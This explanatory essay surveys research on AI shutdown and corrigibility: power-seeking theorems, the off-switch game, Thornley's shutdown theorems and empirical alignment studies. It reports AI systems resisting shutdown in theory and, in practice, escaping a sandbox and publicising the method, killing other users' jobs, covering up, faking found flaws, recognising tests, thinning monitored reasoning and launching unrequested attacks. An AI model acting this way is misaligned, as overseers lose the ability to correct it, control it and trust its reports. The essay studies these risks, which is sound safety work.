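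In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked how many possible goals favour keeping options open. For example, a robot at a junction might shut down if it goes left, but be able to choose any one of three rooms to end up in if it goes right. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four endings. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the rooms has it in the other 18, so three quarters of the possible goals favour going right. With 99 rooms, 99% would. Most goals disfavour shutdown because it closes off every other option.

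The count treats all goals alike, but developers choose particular goals and train for them. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the result to training. They assumed that training fixes an agent's goal only for situations that arise in training, and that all goals that fit the training equally well are equally likely. If an agent would choose shutdown in some new situation under one goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a second, equally likely goal. Under the second goal, an agent that cares enough about the future would choose to stay on. Each additional state of this kind gives another such goal, so shutdown becomes improbable when there are many of them.

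### How much the theorems prove

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to the step from "power would help this agent" to "this agent will pursue power", and from there to "this agent will pursue power until humanity has permanently lost control", though he doesn't dispute the proofs. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. An agent with several goals may likewise choose not to do something that serves only some of them.

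Thorstad also objects that the models combine great practical intelligence with very simple motives. Their agents can outwit all of humanity but cannot represent a reason not to. The models also leave out the designers. In the bit world, the weight on the human region comes from outside the model, and Thorstad says designers could easily make it large.

This last suggestion assumes that the agent has the right idea of what people want for their region. A large weight on the region helps if the agent has this, but supplying it is the difficult part of alignment. In the bit world, an agent that cares about the human region turns as many bits as it can into 1s and burns the rest, which is good for the inhabitants only if they want 1s. Thorstad's point that existing models can reproduce many human moral judgments has a similar weakness, since the orthogonality thesis allows an agent to know a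 moral judgment without acting on it.

But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) is right that no theorem here gives a probability of catastrophe. The assumption behind Krakovna and Kramar's result is especially doubtful. Thorstad points out that current systems learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either. The remaining claim is conditional. If a capable agent plans ahead and doesn't care enough about what people want, it has a reason to resist them, and becoming more capable gives it better ways to do so.

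### The off-switch game

Making an agent care only about what people want may not be enough to keep it under control, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show in *The Off-Switch Game*. The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it isn't sure what benefits her.

1. The robot has an action in mind. It can carry out the action at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait.
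2. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. The action has some value to the human, which she knows and the robot doesn't. If the robot ends up off, the value is 0.

The first case is a human who never makes a mistake. She allows the action only if it is good and presses the switch only if it is bad. Either way, the robot gets the result it wants for her, so waiting for her decision is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Waiting helps because her decision gives the robot information. If lightning might turn the robot off at random, waiting for it would provide no information, and the robot would do at least as well by acting on its best guess.

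Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot is 60% confident that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action if it is bad. If she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, she sometimes blocks a good action or allows a bad one. The value of deferring then falls to 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, which is still more than 2, so the robot should wait.

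Now let the robot learn more, until it is 99% confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 99% confidence, the robot stops deferring to the fallible human, because acting is worth 9.8 and deferring only 9.4. Its goal, the human and the switch are the same as before, and only its knowledge has changed.

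The tipping point is easy to find. Let p be the robot's confidence and e the human's error rate:

Act: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Defer: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

The robot defers to the human as long as it trusts her judgment more than its own. This means deferring is better than acting when p, the robot's confidence that its plan is right, is less than 1 − e, where e is the human's error rate. A more capable agent can stop deferring because it becomes more confident, which raises p, or because it takes on work that people find hard to judge, which raises e. If the human errs 30% of the time because she can't follow the robot's plan, the robot stops deferring at 70% confidence.

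Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is what the robot gains by deferring to the human instead of taking its next best option. In the first term, σ² measures the robot's uncertainty, and E[π′] measures how closely the human's decision follows the true value of the action. In the second term, |μ| is how strongly the robot favours its best guess, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules that guess. The first term shrinks as the robot's uncertainty shrinks, and any chance that the human will overrule a good decision reduces the gain from deferring.

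Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what its user wants is harmless but useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Further uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose agents because they have a great many.

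The same conflict arises under other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and any kind of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything the robot sees. In that setting, giving either player more information can make the robot defer to the human more or less, so better communication isn't a reliable fix.

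### Confident and wrong

Someone who favours capable agents can reply that the robot in the example is right to override. If it is correct 99 times in 100, as it estimates, people get 9.8 on average instead of 9.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and agree that the car shouldn't give the child an off switch. A hospital agent that knows far more than the night pharmacist may be in the same position as the car.

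The reply is correct about agents whose confidence is justified, but the robot acts on its confidence even when it is unjustified. Suppose it is 99% confident but correct only 60% of the time. It calculates a value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2 on average, and deferring is worth 5.5. People therefore lose an average of 3.5 each time, because the robot also acts in the cases where they needed the switch.

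Learning more facts doesn't necessarily cure this kind of error. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, though it isn't sure which colour that is. When horrified people run for the off switch, the AI can conclude that it got the colour wrong, but not that they don't want paperclips, because it never considered that possibility. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes a related objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the theory behind the off-switch game. In that theory, an agent learns a person's goals by observing her, but if programmers make a mistake in the goals the agent considers possible, it may no longer have a reason to obey a shutdown command.

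Yudkowsky and others who share his view call the deeper difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipate part of it, acknowledging that the human in their game can inform the robot only by pressing the switch. If the robot could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide what to do.

*Updated deference*, an article on LessWrong, considers an AI that thinks any of three goals could be right and believes that people know which one is. Suppose, for illustration, that the three are equally likely and that achieving the right one is worth 9. If the AI picks one and pursues it, it can expect 3. If it lets people shut it down and pursue the right goal themselves, less efficiently, it might expect 6, so accepting shutdown is better than guessing. But it could also stay on, watch people until it knows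 the right goal, and then pursue that goal itself. If the delay reduces the value by 1, this option is worth 8, and the AI no longer has a reason to accept shutdown. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

If one of the three goals is right and the AI identifies it correctly, people should be happy with the result. If all three are wrong, the AI will watch people carefully, settle on the least bad goal and protect it.

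An AI that can't learn about its goal from human behaviour wouldn't delay shutdown to study people, but it wouldn't learn anything from a shutdown command either. If some of its uncertainty can never go away, it will eventually average over what remains and behave as if it had a fixed goal. Uncertainty therefore gives an agent less reason to listen to people as it finishes learning. If developers knew how to write starting beliefs that always led to the right goal, they wouldn't need the agent to be correctable.

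### Corrigibility as a design goal

Nate Soares and colleagues made corrigibility a design goal in its own right in *Corrigibility* (2015). They want an agent to accept correction without manipulating anyone. They also want it to tend to repair safety measures that break, and to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems.

*Human Control* (2023) shows why obedience at the moment of shutdown isn't enough. It models an agent that first makes a decision that can influence whether the human asks it to stop, then decides whether to obey. It also distinguishes obeying from actually shutting down, which requires stopping any subagents too. A hospital agent that hides a shortage may never be told to stop, and one that stops its main program but leaves a copy placing orders has obeyed without shutting down.

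A simple way to remove an agent's motive for resisting shutdown is to compensate it for the reward it would lose. If it expects 10 from finishing its task and 0 from shutdown, its designers can add a bonus of 10 whenever somebody presses the button. It then gains nothing by protecting itself, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. If the bonus is 11, it has an incentive to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues found that, at best, this approach makes an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a robot that treats the human's decision as random and so ignores the human's reasons for pressing the button.

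### Thornley's theorems and patience

Thornley asks which features of an agent lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. His theorems cover agents that can interfere and that pursue some goal competently when nobody is trying to stop them. He says an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it acts as though it does, so the theorems can apply to agents without feelings or a conscious wish to live.

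The First Theorem concerns an agent that thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, favors higher chances of the outcomes it prefers, and doesn't mind interfering with the shutdown button as such. If this agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. For example, if there is a 30% chance that someone presses the button and the agent can reduce this to 10%, it will do so. If it prefers that the button be pressed, it will try to make that happen. Giving an agent a desire to be shut down therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it might misbehave until someone presses the button.

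The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference either way, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom lack a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. If it has no preference between 3 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a long life to 3 in a short one, because it prefers 4 in a long life to 3 in a long life. By the same reasoning, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and which one it gets depends on whether the button is pressed.

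This depends on a condition called Completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two options or regard them as exactly equal. People don't always do this. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and may still be unable to if the salary in law is slightly higher.

Resisting shutdown takes time away from an agent's task, which may discourage it from resisting. The Third Theorem shows that this deterrent weakens as the agent becomes more patient, meaning more willing to accept a loss now for a gain later.

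Thornley suggests that a useful fact-finding agent should at least prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today (he uses successive time steps rather than days). Suppose someone will press the agent's shutdown button tomorrow unless it spends today preventing this. If it ignores the button, it discovers 50 facts today and then stops. If it spends today preventing the shutdown, it discovers nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow. If the agent also sees no difference between shutting down tomorrow and spending tomorrow idle before shutting down, its preference for 101 facts later over 50 now commits it to preventing the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up 60 or 90 facts today for the same 101 tomorrow.

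An agent with no patience would never make this sacrifice, but it would also be nearly useless. Thornley expects that it would seem to flail wildly, because it would ignore everything beyond its next action. An agent that does several hours of research has to read before it writes and test before it reports, accepting a small loss each time for a larger gain later. The same patience makes it worthwhile for the agent to prepare against a shutdown that is still some way off. Developers who want agents to manage longer tasks therefore need more patient agents, which are harder to shut down. They could still keep an agent under control if it always lost more than it gained by interfering, but a more capable agent can probably find ways to interfere that require giving up less.

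Thorstad objects that this account leaves out the effect of the request itself. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog drops it. The dog generally prefers to eat such things, but prefers to drop them once he has asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working until someone tells it to stop. The request might also change the agent's beliefs, because people who urgently want it to stop may have noticed that it is about to do something terrible.

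The off-switch example supports him on this point. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10, an agent with 99% confidence expects −0.1 from acting and about 8.9 from deferring to the human who errs 5% of the time. It therefore defers again. An agent that takes small risks of disaster seriously is much easier to stop than one that expects only modest losses. But this helps only if the agent considers the outcome a disaster, and the paperclip-maker from the earlier example doesn't.

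The First Theorem would not apply to an agent that respects requests for their own sake, since it would be averse to interfering with the button. Thornley considers training agents to have this attitude but doubts that anyone could verify that the training had worked. If developers rewarded an agent for not blocking the button until it never did so, they still would not know whether it had learned to avoid interference in general or only the tricks they had tested. It might still build a decoy button or persuade people not to press the real one. Its aversion might also be strong enough to resist every temptation in training but too weak to resist a much larger one later. Thorstad thinks an agent could be imperfectly obedient and still be very far from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He says his dog doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. But the dog couldn't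 eat him even if it tried, and Thornley is concerned with agents that are capable of causing a catastrophe.

### Keeping the ability and removing the resistance

Several proposals try to avoid the conflict by changing how an agent learns or chooses. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods can reach the same best policy they would have reached without interruptions, as long as the interruptions are limited in frequency. This keeps interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but the result doesn't show whether an agent that understands its off switch will leave it alone.

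Another idea, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, is to build an agent that accepts any good-enough plan instead of searching for the best one. Such an agent might stop at a reasonable number of paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because building a powerful second agent that does maximise paperclips is also a good-enough plan.

Thornley's own approach is to give up Completeness. In work with Carissa Cullen and others, he trains agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent would prefer 5 facts to 4 in a short life, and 5 to 4 in a long one, but would have no preference between a short life and a long one. It should then have no reason to give anything up for a longer life.

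The researchers test this in a small grid world where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. Their reward scheme encourages the agent to choose randomly between the available lengths and to collect as many coins as it can within whichever length it gets. The agents learn to do both almost perfectly, which is encouraging. But an agent in a grid world cannot mislead an operator or hide a copy of itself, and an agent that is neutral about how long it runs can still deceive people about what it does while running.

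Neutrality can also make an agent less useful. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 3. An ordinary agent always makes the game longer and collects 3, while a neutral agent does so half the time and averages 2. If the long game offers 101 coins, the neutral agent averages 51, and the gap grows from 1 coin to 50. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could do in a game of the same length.

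*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It treats shutdown as part of a wider game in which an AI assists a person, and it requires that whenever the person wants a shutdown, some other choice is better for the AI than blocking it. Thornley's approach relies on incomplete preferences, while non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank another however much of the second is at stake. Such a priority could, in theory, answer Thornley's worry about an aversion that is too weak, but developers would still have to train it into a real agent and recognise every form that blocking can take.

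Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax and thinks designers should find out how much resistance to expect, and why it arises, before accepting the loss.

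## What tests and incidents show as models grow more capable

Developers test new models for deception, recklessness and reluctance to accept correction. In these tests, the best recent models misbehave less often than most of their predecessors. The total risk can still rise, because people give better models more work and more access.

Suppose an agent does a million tasks a year and misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000. Its successor misbehaves in only 1 of every 10,000, but companies find it so useful that they give it fifty times as many tasks:

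Old agent: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 incidents

New agent: 50,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 5,000 incidents

The rate of misbehavior has fallen by 90%, yet the number of incidents has risen fivefold. If the new agent's skills also let it do three times as much damage per incident, the total harm is fifteen times as large. To keep harm at its old level, the developer would have to cut the rate of misbehavior to 1 in 150,000. A developer's claim that its models are better aligned and its critics' claim that they have become more dangerous can therefore both be true.

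### Knowing about ethics and acting on it

Some safety scores rise simply because models know more. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such scores among the safety tests then in use. They combined the results of twelve knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking on this score correlated with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings match exactly, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Every safety test is scored so that a higher number represents a safer result.

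| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user favours | −67% |

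The more capable models were better at recognising what is right but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as a rule, because only measurement can show whether scores on a particular test track capability.

In the off-switch game, a robot stops deferring to people once it is confident enough, so it matters whether its confidence is well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy was a poor guide to its calibration error, with a correlation of only 20%. Models trained to chat were also worse calibrated, on average, than models without that training. A more knowledgeable agent may therefore be no better at judging when to defer.

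These models are far behind current ones, and comparing models from different companies can't separate the effect of capability from that of each company's training, which can include training against sycophancy. The study is still a good reason to ask whether a rising safety score reflects better behaviour or only a better understanding of the questions.

### Whether models acquire stable preferences

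The theorems about power-seeking and shutdown concern agents with consistent goals, and it isn't obvious that language models have any. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such goals by asking 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever option came first.

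They then checked whether a single scale of values could explain each model's choices. The scale gives every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency, and predicts how often the model will choose x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The normal distribution function, Φ, converts the gap in value between x and y into the probability that the model chooses x. If x is worth 1 more than y and each value has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

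The scale of value fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their most valued answer over 60% of the time. Larger models were also more decisive. This is a problem for Thornley's approach to shutdown, which needs agents that lack a preference between some outcomes, though developers might still be able to train agents to lack those preferences.

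To measure corrigibility, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and checked whether the model most disliked the reversals of its strongest preferences. This pattern was stronger in larger models, as one would expect if they valued keeping their goals. But a model can dislike a change without resisting it, and the researchers say their results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

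Larger models also had more similar preferences, which the researchers suspect is because they learn from much the same text. This similarity doesn't necessarily mean the models are converging on sound morals, since some of their preferences are hard to defend. GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More encouragingly, larger models were strongly averse to gaining power by force, with some exceptions.

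Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, doubt that a good fit of this kind is evidence of real values. If a model prefers a mild treatment for a disease to a new park, it should also prefer a complete cure to the park. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, had an AI model write seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A series passed only if the tested model never became less likely to choose the outcome as the versions improved.

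| Model | Series that passed without reasoning | Series that passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best, and all three did better when given time to reason. The test is strict, since each comparison has only 20 trials and one stray answer can make a series fail. But this alone doesn't explain why the largest model did worse than the middle-sized one.

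A model's stated preferences may also have little influence on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly as rewards for good essays, translations and other writing. They conclude that a model's coherent choices in a questionnaire are not evidence that those preferences motivate it elsewhere. Another critique, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), argues that the setting in which people use a model changes the preferences researchers measure. If so, the spread in Mazeika and colleagues' formula may treat real differences between settings as noise.

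These criticisms make it doubtful that a low corrigibility score predicts resistance to shutdown, but they give little reason to expect large models to be reliably good. Ajayi and colleagues think people can trust an agent in unfamiliar situations only if its values are coherent, because otherwise its good conduct in one case is weak evidence of how it will act in the next.

### Consistent and erratic errors

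An agent can also do harm without pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a consistent part and an erratic part:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose the hospital agent should order 100 boxes of a drug. If it always orders 103, it has a bias of 3, no variance and a squared error of 9. If it orders 97 half the time and 103 the other half, it has no bias and a variance of 9, so its average squared error is the same. An agent that always orders too much may have the wrong goal, while one that errs in both directions is just unreliable. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the agent that always orders 103 and 1 for the agent that varies between 97 and 103.

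Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety scenarios, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance between attempts. Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more erratic, although they were about as accurate.

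Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their consistent errors (bias) shrank faster than their inconsistent ones (variance), which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

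Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent that can't keep to a plan is unlikely to carry out a long one against its operators, so this is some evidence that advanced AI won't behave like the patient agent in Thornley's theorems, which gives up progress now to prevent a later shutdown.

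But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance shrink. If squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, the share rises from 40% to 75%. The tasks also had clear right answers, whereas the hospital rewarded its agent for a clean database when people wanted full shelves. Hägele and colleagues worry that when the training objective is wrong, that mistake will come to dominate as models grow more capable, because a better model will pursue the wrong objective more accurately.

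Erratic errors are easier to correct when people can compare several attempts. In the study, averaging o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This seldom works for agents, because once an agent has deleted a file or sent an order, nobody can average that action with a better one.

### Which knowledge a model receives

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the content of what language models learned while keeping the amount nearly constant. People who want to give agents as much knowledge as possible don't make this distinction. The paper compared four fairly small models, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. One learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents,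 which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's synthetic documents, AIs behaved badly when the stakes were high, and in the other's they behaved well.

The models then had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many goals, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The researchers had written no matching documents for some scenarios, to test whether the lessons carried over.

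| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and they worked better than removing the subject. Most of the difference remained after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained with extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. Average capability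 scores over seven tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

The experiment counts against the idea that learning more makes a model good, whatever it learns, and against using ignorance of bad behaviour as the main defence. It also complicates Campolo's proposed test of moral convergence, because a model that acts well without moral instructions may be imitating the well-behaved AIs it has read about.

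Choosing the better of two written options is very different from working unsupervised for several hours, which these models are too small to do. There is slight evidence that the same mechanism operates in larger models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) attributes the blackmail that Claude models have attempted as agents to behaviour they learned in initial training, which later training failed to suppress.

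### How far the experiments reach

To review the evidence on loss of control, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend). Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points toward it but has serious flaws. They don't assign it a probability.

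Strategic deception had the broadest support, from seven assessments, though it isn't clear whether the models were pursuing a goal or only following patterns in artificial prompts. The two studies of whether agents can copy themselves and keep running had conflicting results. The evidence weighed slightly against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. The studies that did find it couldn't rule out that the models described themselves correctly by drawing on memorised facts.

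None of the studies was a reliable guide to behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues add that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, so a more representative sample might look less alarming. But the studies cover models only up to mid-2025, which could bias the picture the other way. For the most dangerous abilities, better experiments may never be possible, since a responsible researcher can't release an agent on the internet to see whether it spreads.

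### Well aligned and risky at once

Real use provides some of the evidence that these experiments lack. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company called it the "best-aligned model" it had released, by a significant margin and on nearly every dimension it could measure, but also believed the model probably posed the "greatest alignment-related risk" of any to date.

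Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the expert for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, and its work is often hard for users to follow. Users are also tempted to watch it less closely because it usually does well. Anthropic admits that it too gave the model more access and checked on it less often.

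Attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as attempts to misuse the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview's own deceptive behaviour was also down by more than half. When Anthropic monitored coding sessions, it found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions, all involving early versions of the model. At a rate of one in a million, a billion sessions would still contain a thousand cover-ups.

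The rare failures were more serious than those of weaker models. A researcher asked an early version to end one test on a shared server, and it shut down similar tests belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version was told to try to break out of a restricted computer and send a message. It succeeded, then posted details of how it had done so on several public websites without being asked.

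Anthropic is fairly confident that the early versions were trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. This distinction matters for prevention. An agent that ignores limits on its task needs to understand those limits better or have a stronger motive to respect them. If an agent wants power for itself, developers would also have to stop it from using whatever access it gained.

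Mythos Preview behaved better on average than earlier models but worse under certain kinds of pressure. When outside evaluators began a session with text in which the model appeared to have sabotaged its own safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Early versions were also more aggressive than their predecessors in a business competition when instructed to pursue a single goal.

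Anthropic's advance tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which came to light only during monitored use inside the company. Staff had examined the first usable version for 24 hours before allowing it to do agentic work, and they found no reason to stop. Anthropic says its automated tests were poor at reproducing the long sessions on networked computers in which the serious incidents occurred.

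In the mountain guide comparison, an expert guide is more dangerous only if somebody sends her up a harder mountain. Similarly, Anthropic could in principle have kept the model's improved behaviour without giving it more autonomy or access than before, though it would have lost some of the benefit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a danger that this would only partly address, in which unauthorised users gain access to the model and cause a loss of control, deliberately or by accident.

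### How Anthropic's risk ratings have changed

Anthropic's risk update separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds:

Chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

If better alignment halves the chance that a model attempts something harmful, but greater skill triples the chance that it succeeds, the risk rises by 50%. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also found mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and acknowledged that the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

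Risk ratings for Anthropic's models have slowly risen. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. By August 2026, the company had raised its broad estimate from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Alignment scores also haven't improved with every release. Claude Mythos 5 behaved slightly less well in Anthropic's tests than the earlier Mythos Preview.

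These ratings are Anthropic's own judgments, and nobody can convert "low" into an expected number of incidents. They also depend on what the company's tests can detect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, highlights Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have revealed any coherent wrong goal Mythos Preview had. That argument is weaker if the model can tell when it is being assessed.

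### When models recognise a test

In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that argues for slowing AI development, reports that researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found it could recognise a test about half the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since considering that something might be a test is different from being able to tell. Anthropic hadn't applied its method to earlier models, so its figure doesn't show a trend.

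A model that gets better at recognising tests can appear to behave better without any change in how it treats its users. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects half of its tests, the developer will measure a rate of 2%, half the real rate. If it suspects 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.4%.

This is the worst case, because a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic considers its 29% low enough that, together with other evidence, it has a reasonably complete picture. But good results alone can't show whether a model is well behaved or only careful when it thinks it is being watched.

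Developers also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works, known as its chain of thought. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra wrote much less of it after learning that somebody was reading it. That leaves developers with less to check, though it doesn't prove that Astra was hiding anything. According to the same account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, calling it the world's most intelligent and aligned model.

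Mythos Preview's written reasoning also had gaps. Anthropic found that in a few training sessions, the model considered how a grader would score its work without mentioning it there. The company noticed only because it could examine the model's internal activity. During some of the early cover-ups, it also found internal activity associated with concealment, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. More capable models can therefore make written reasoning less useful for monitoring while researchers develop ways to monitor internal activity. It isn't clear whether the models or these methods will improve faster, and outsiders usually can't examine a company's model internally.

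### Acting beyond the task

The Next Web reported in September 2026 on tests of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In a simulated network, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks reach a victim through software or services it gets from someone else. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed one in 6.3% of runs.

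This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The model looked for access that nobody had granted it just to finish an ordinary task.

Early versions sometimes faked success instead. When asked to find security flaws in a program, they occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as if they had already been there. The hospital agent that alters its shortage records does much the same thing. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, and found no clear case in the final version.

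These rates come from one company's own use of the model, and Anthropic says cover-ups may be more common in other kinds of work. The attempts it detected to get around restrictions were never subtle and often failed, but monitoring is more likely to miss subtle attempts. A more skilful model might succeed where this one failed, so the harm could grow even if the rate of attempts stayed the same.

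## Whether alignment research needs more capable systems

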